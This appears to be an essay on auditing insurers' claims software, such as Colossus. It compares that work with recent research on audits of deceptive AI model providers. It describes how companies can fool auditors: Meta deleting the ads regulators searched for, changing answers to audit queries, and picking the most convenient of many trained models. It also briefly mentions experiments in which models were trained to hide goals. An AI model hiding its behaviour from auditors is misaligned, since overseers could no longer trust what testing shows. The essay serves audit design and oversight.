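The social media company Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators were using to look for fraudulent advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators would have seen fewer scams than ordinary users did. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites this episode, which Reuters had reported.

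Godinot and colleagues calculate how little a company might need to cheat to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor sends 400 queries, half from each of two groups, and the gap between the groups' approval rates is one percentage point above the permitted limit. The company can pass by changing two answers. If the auditor already knows the correct answers to 20 of the queries and the company can't tell which ones, the chance of catching at least one change is just under 10 percent.

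Their remedy is to make the company answer a much larger set of queries without knowing which ones the auditor will use. The company must then change many more answers to be confident of passing, which makes the company easier to catch.

Insurance regulators can get similar protection more simply by auditing closed claims chosen at random. An insurer that recognised a test claim might treat it generously, but it can't change what it paid someone two years ago. It could still alter the file, so regulators should check some payments and medical records with claimants and their doctors.

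A company can also steer a system without falsifying any answers. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh et al., 2026) distinguishes editing a model's parameters from training many reasonable models and keeping the one with the most convenient results. Documentation and query testing may reveal neither practice. An auditor with the training data and code can detect edited parameters by trying to reproduce the model, but a model the company picked from many will reproduce perfectly. To detect that choice, the auditor needs a plan the company filed before it began training the models.

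Rebuilding an insurer's calibration can miss steering done through the choice of exclusion rules. Suppose five defensible rules for excluding claims give values of $23, $24, $25, $26 and $27 a point. If an insurer tries all five and adopts the $23 rule, a recalculation would find no error. Fixing the rules in advance would make this harder, and Allstate's 2010 procedure partly did so by specifying most exclusions before anyone saw the new data. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, including some for insurance, and found that none of the fields they covered requires companies to file plans that set such rules in advance.

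### Where the comparison with learned models fails

A log can show a change to one of Colossus's dollar values in a single line that anyone can read. A large language model has billions of parameters, and the cause of a behaviour may be spread across many of them, so a reader could learn from a log that the parameters had changed without learning what the change did.

An insurer that replaced Colossus with a model trained on past settlements could still lower payments by choosing which settlements to train on, and there might be no dollar value per point for an auditor to inspect. The auditor could test for this by retraining the model with the excluded settlements restored. Random variation in training could also change individual results, so the auditor would have to repeat the training several times to separate the two effects.

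Rerunning old claims carries over more easily to models, because an auditor can run the same claims through two versions without understanding how either works, provided the company has kept the earlier one. Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions so that a disputed decision can be checked using the version that made it.

In the experiments with hidden goals, researchers trained the models themselves to hide their behaviour, whereas plaintiffs in the insurance lawsuits allege that people set up or used a program to pay less. Those people wrote memos, attended meetings and received bonuses, so investigators can learn about their motives without analysing any software.

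Regulators could still borrow the researchers' method. They could make several copies of a claims program and a set of test files, lower the dollar values in some copies, alter the entries in others and leave the rest unchanged. Examiners would then try to find the problems without knowing which copies had been changed. Repeating this with cuts of different sizes would show how large a cut has to be before examiners notice it, and how often they raise a false alarm. The states already had money for this in the examiner training fund that Allstate paid for.
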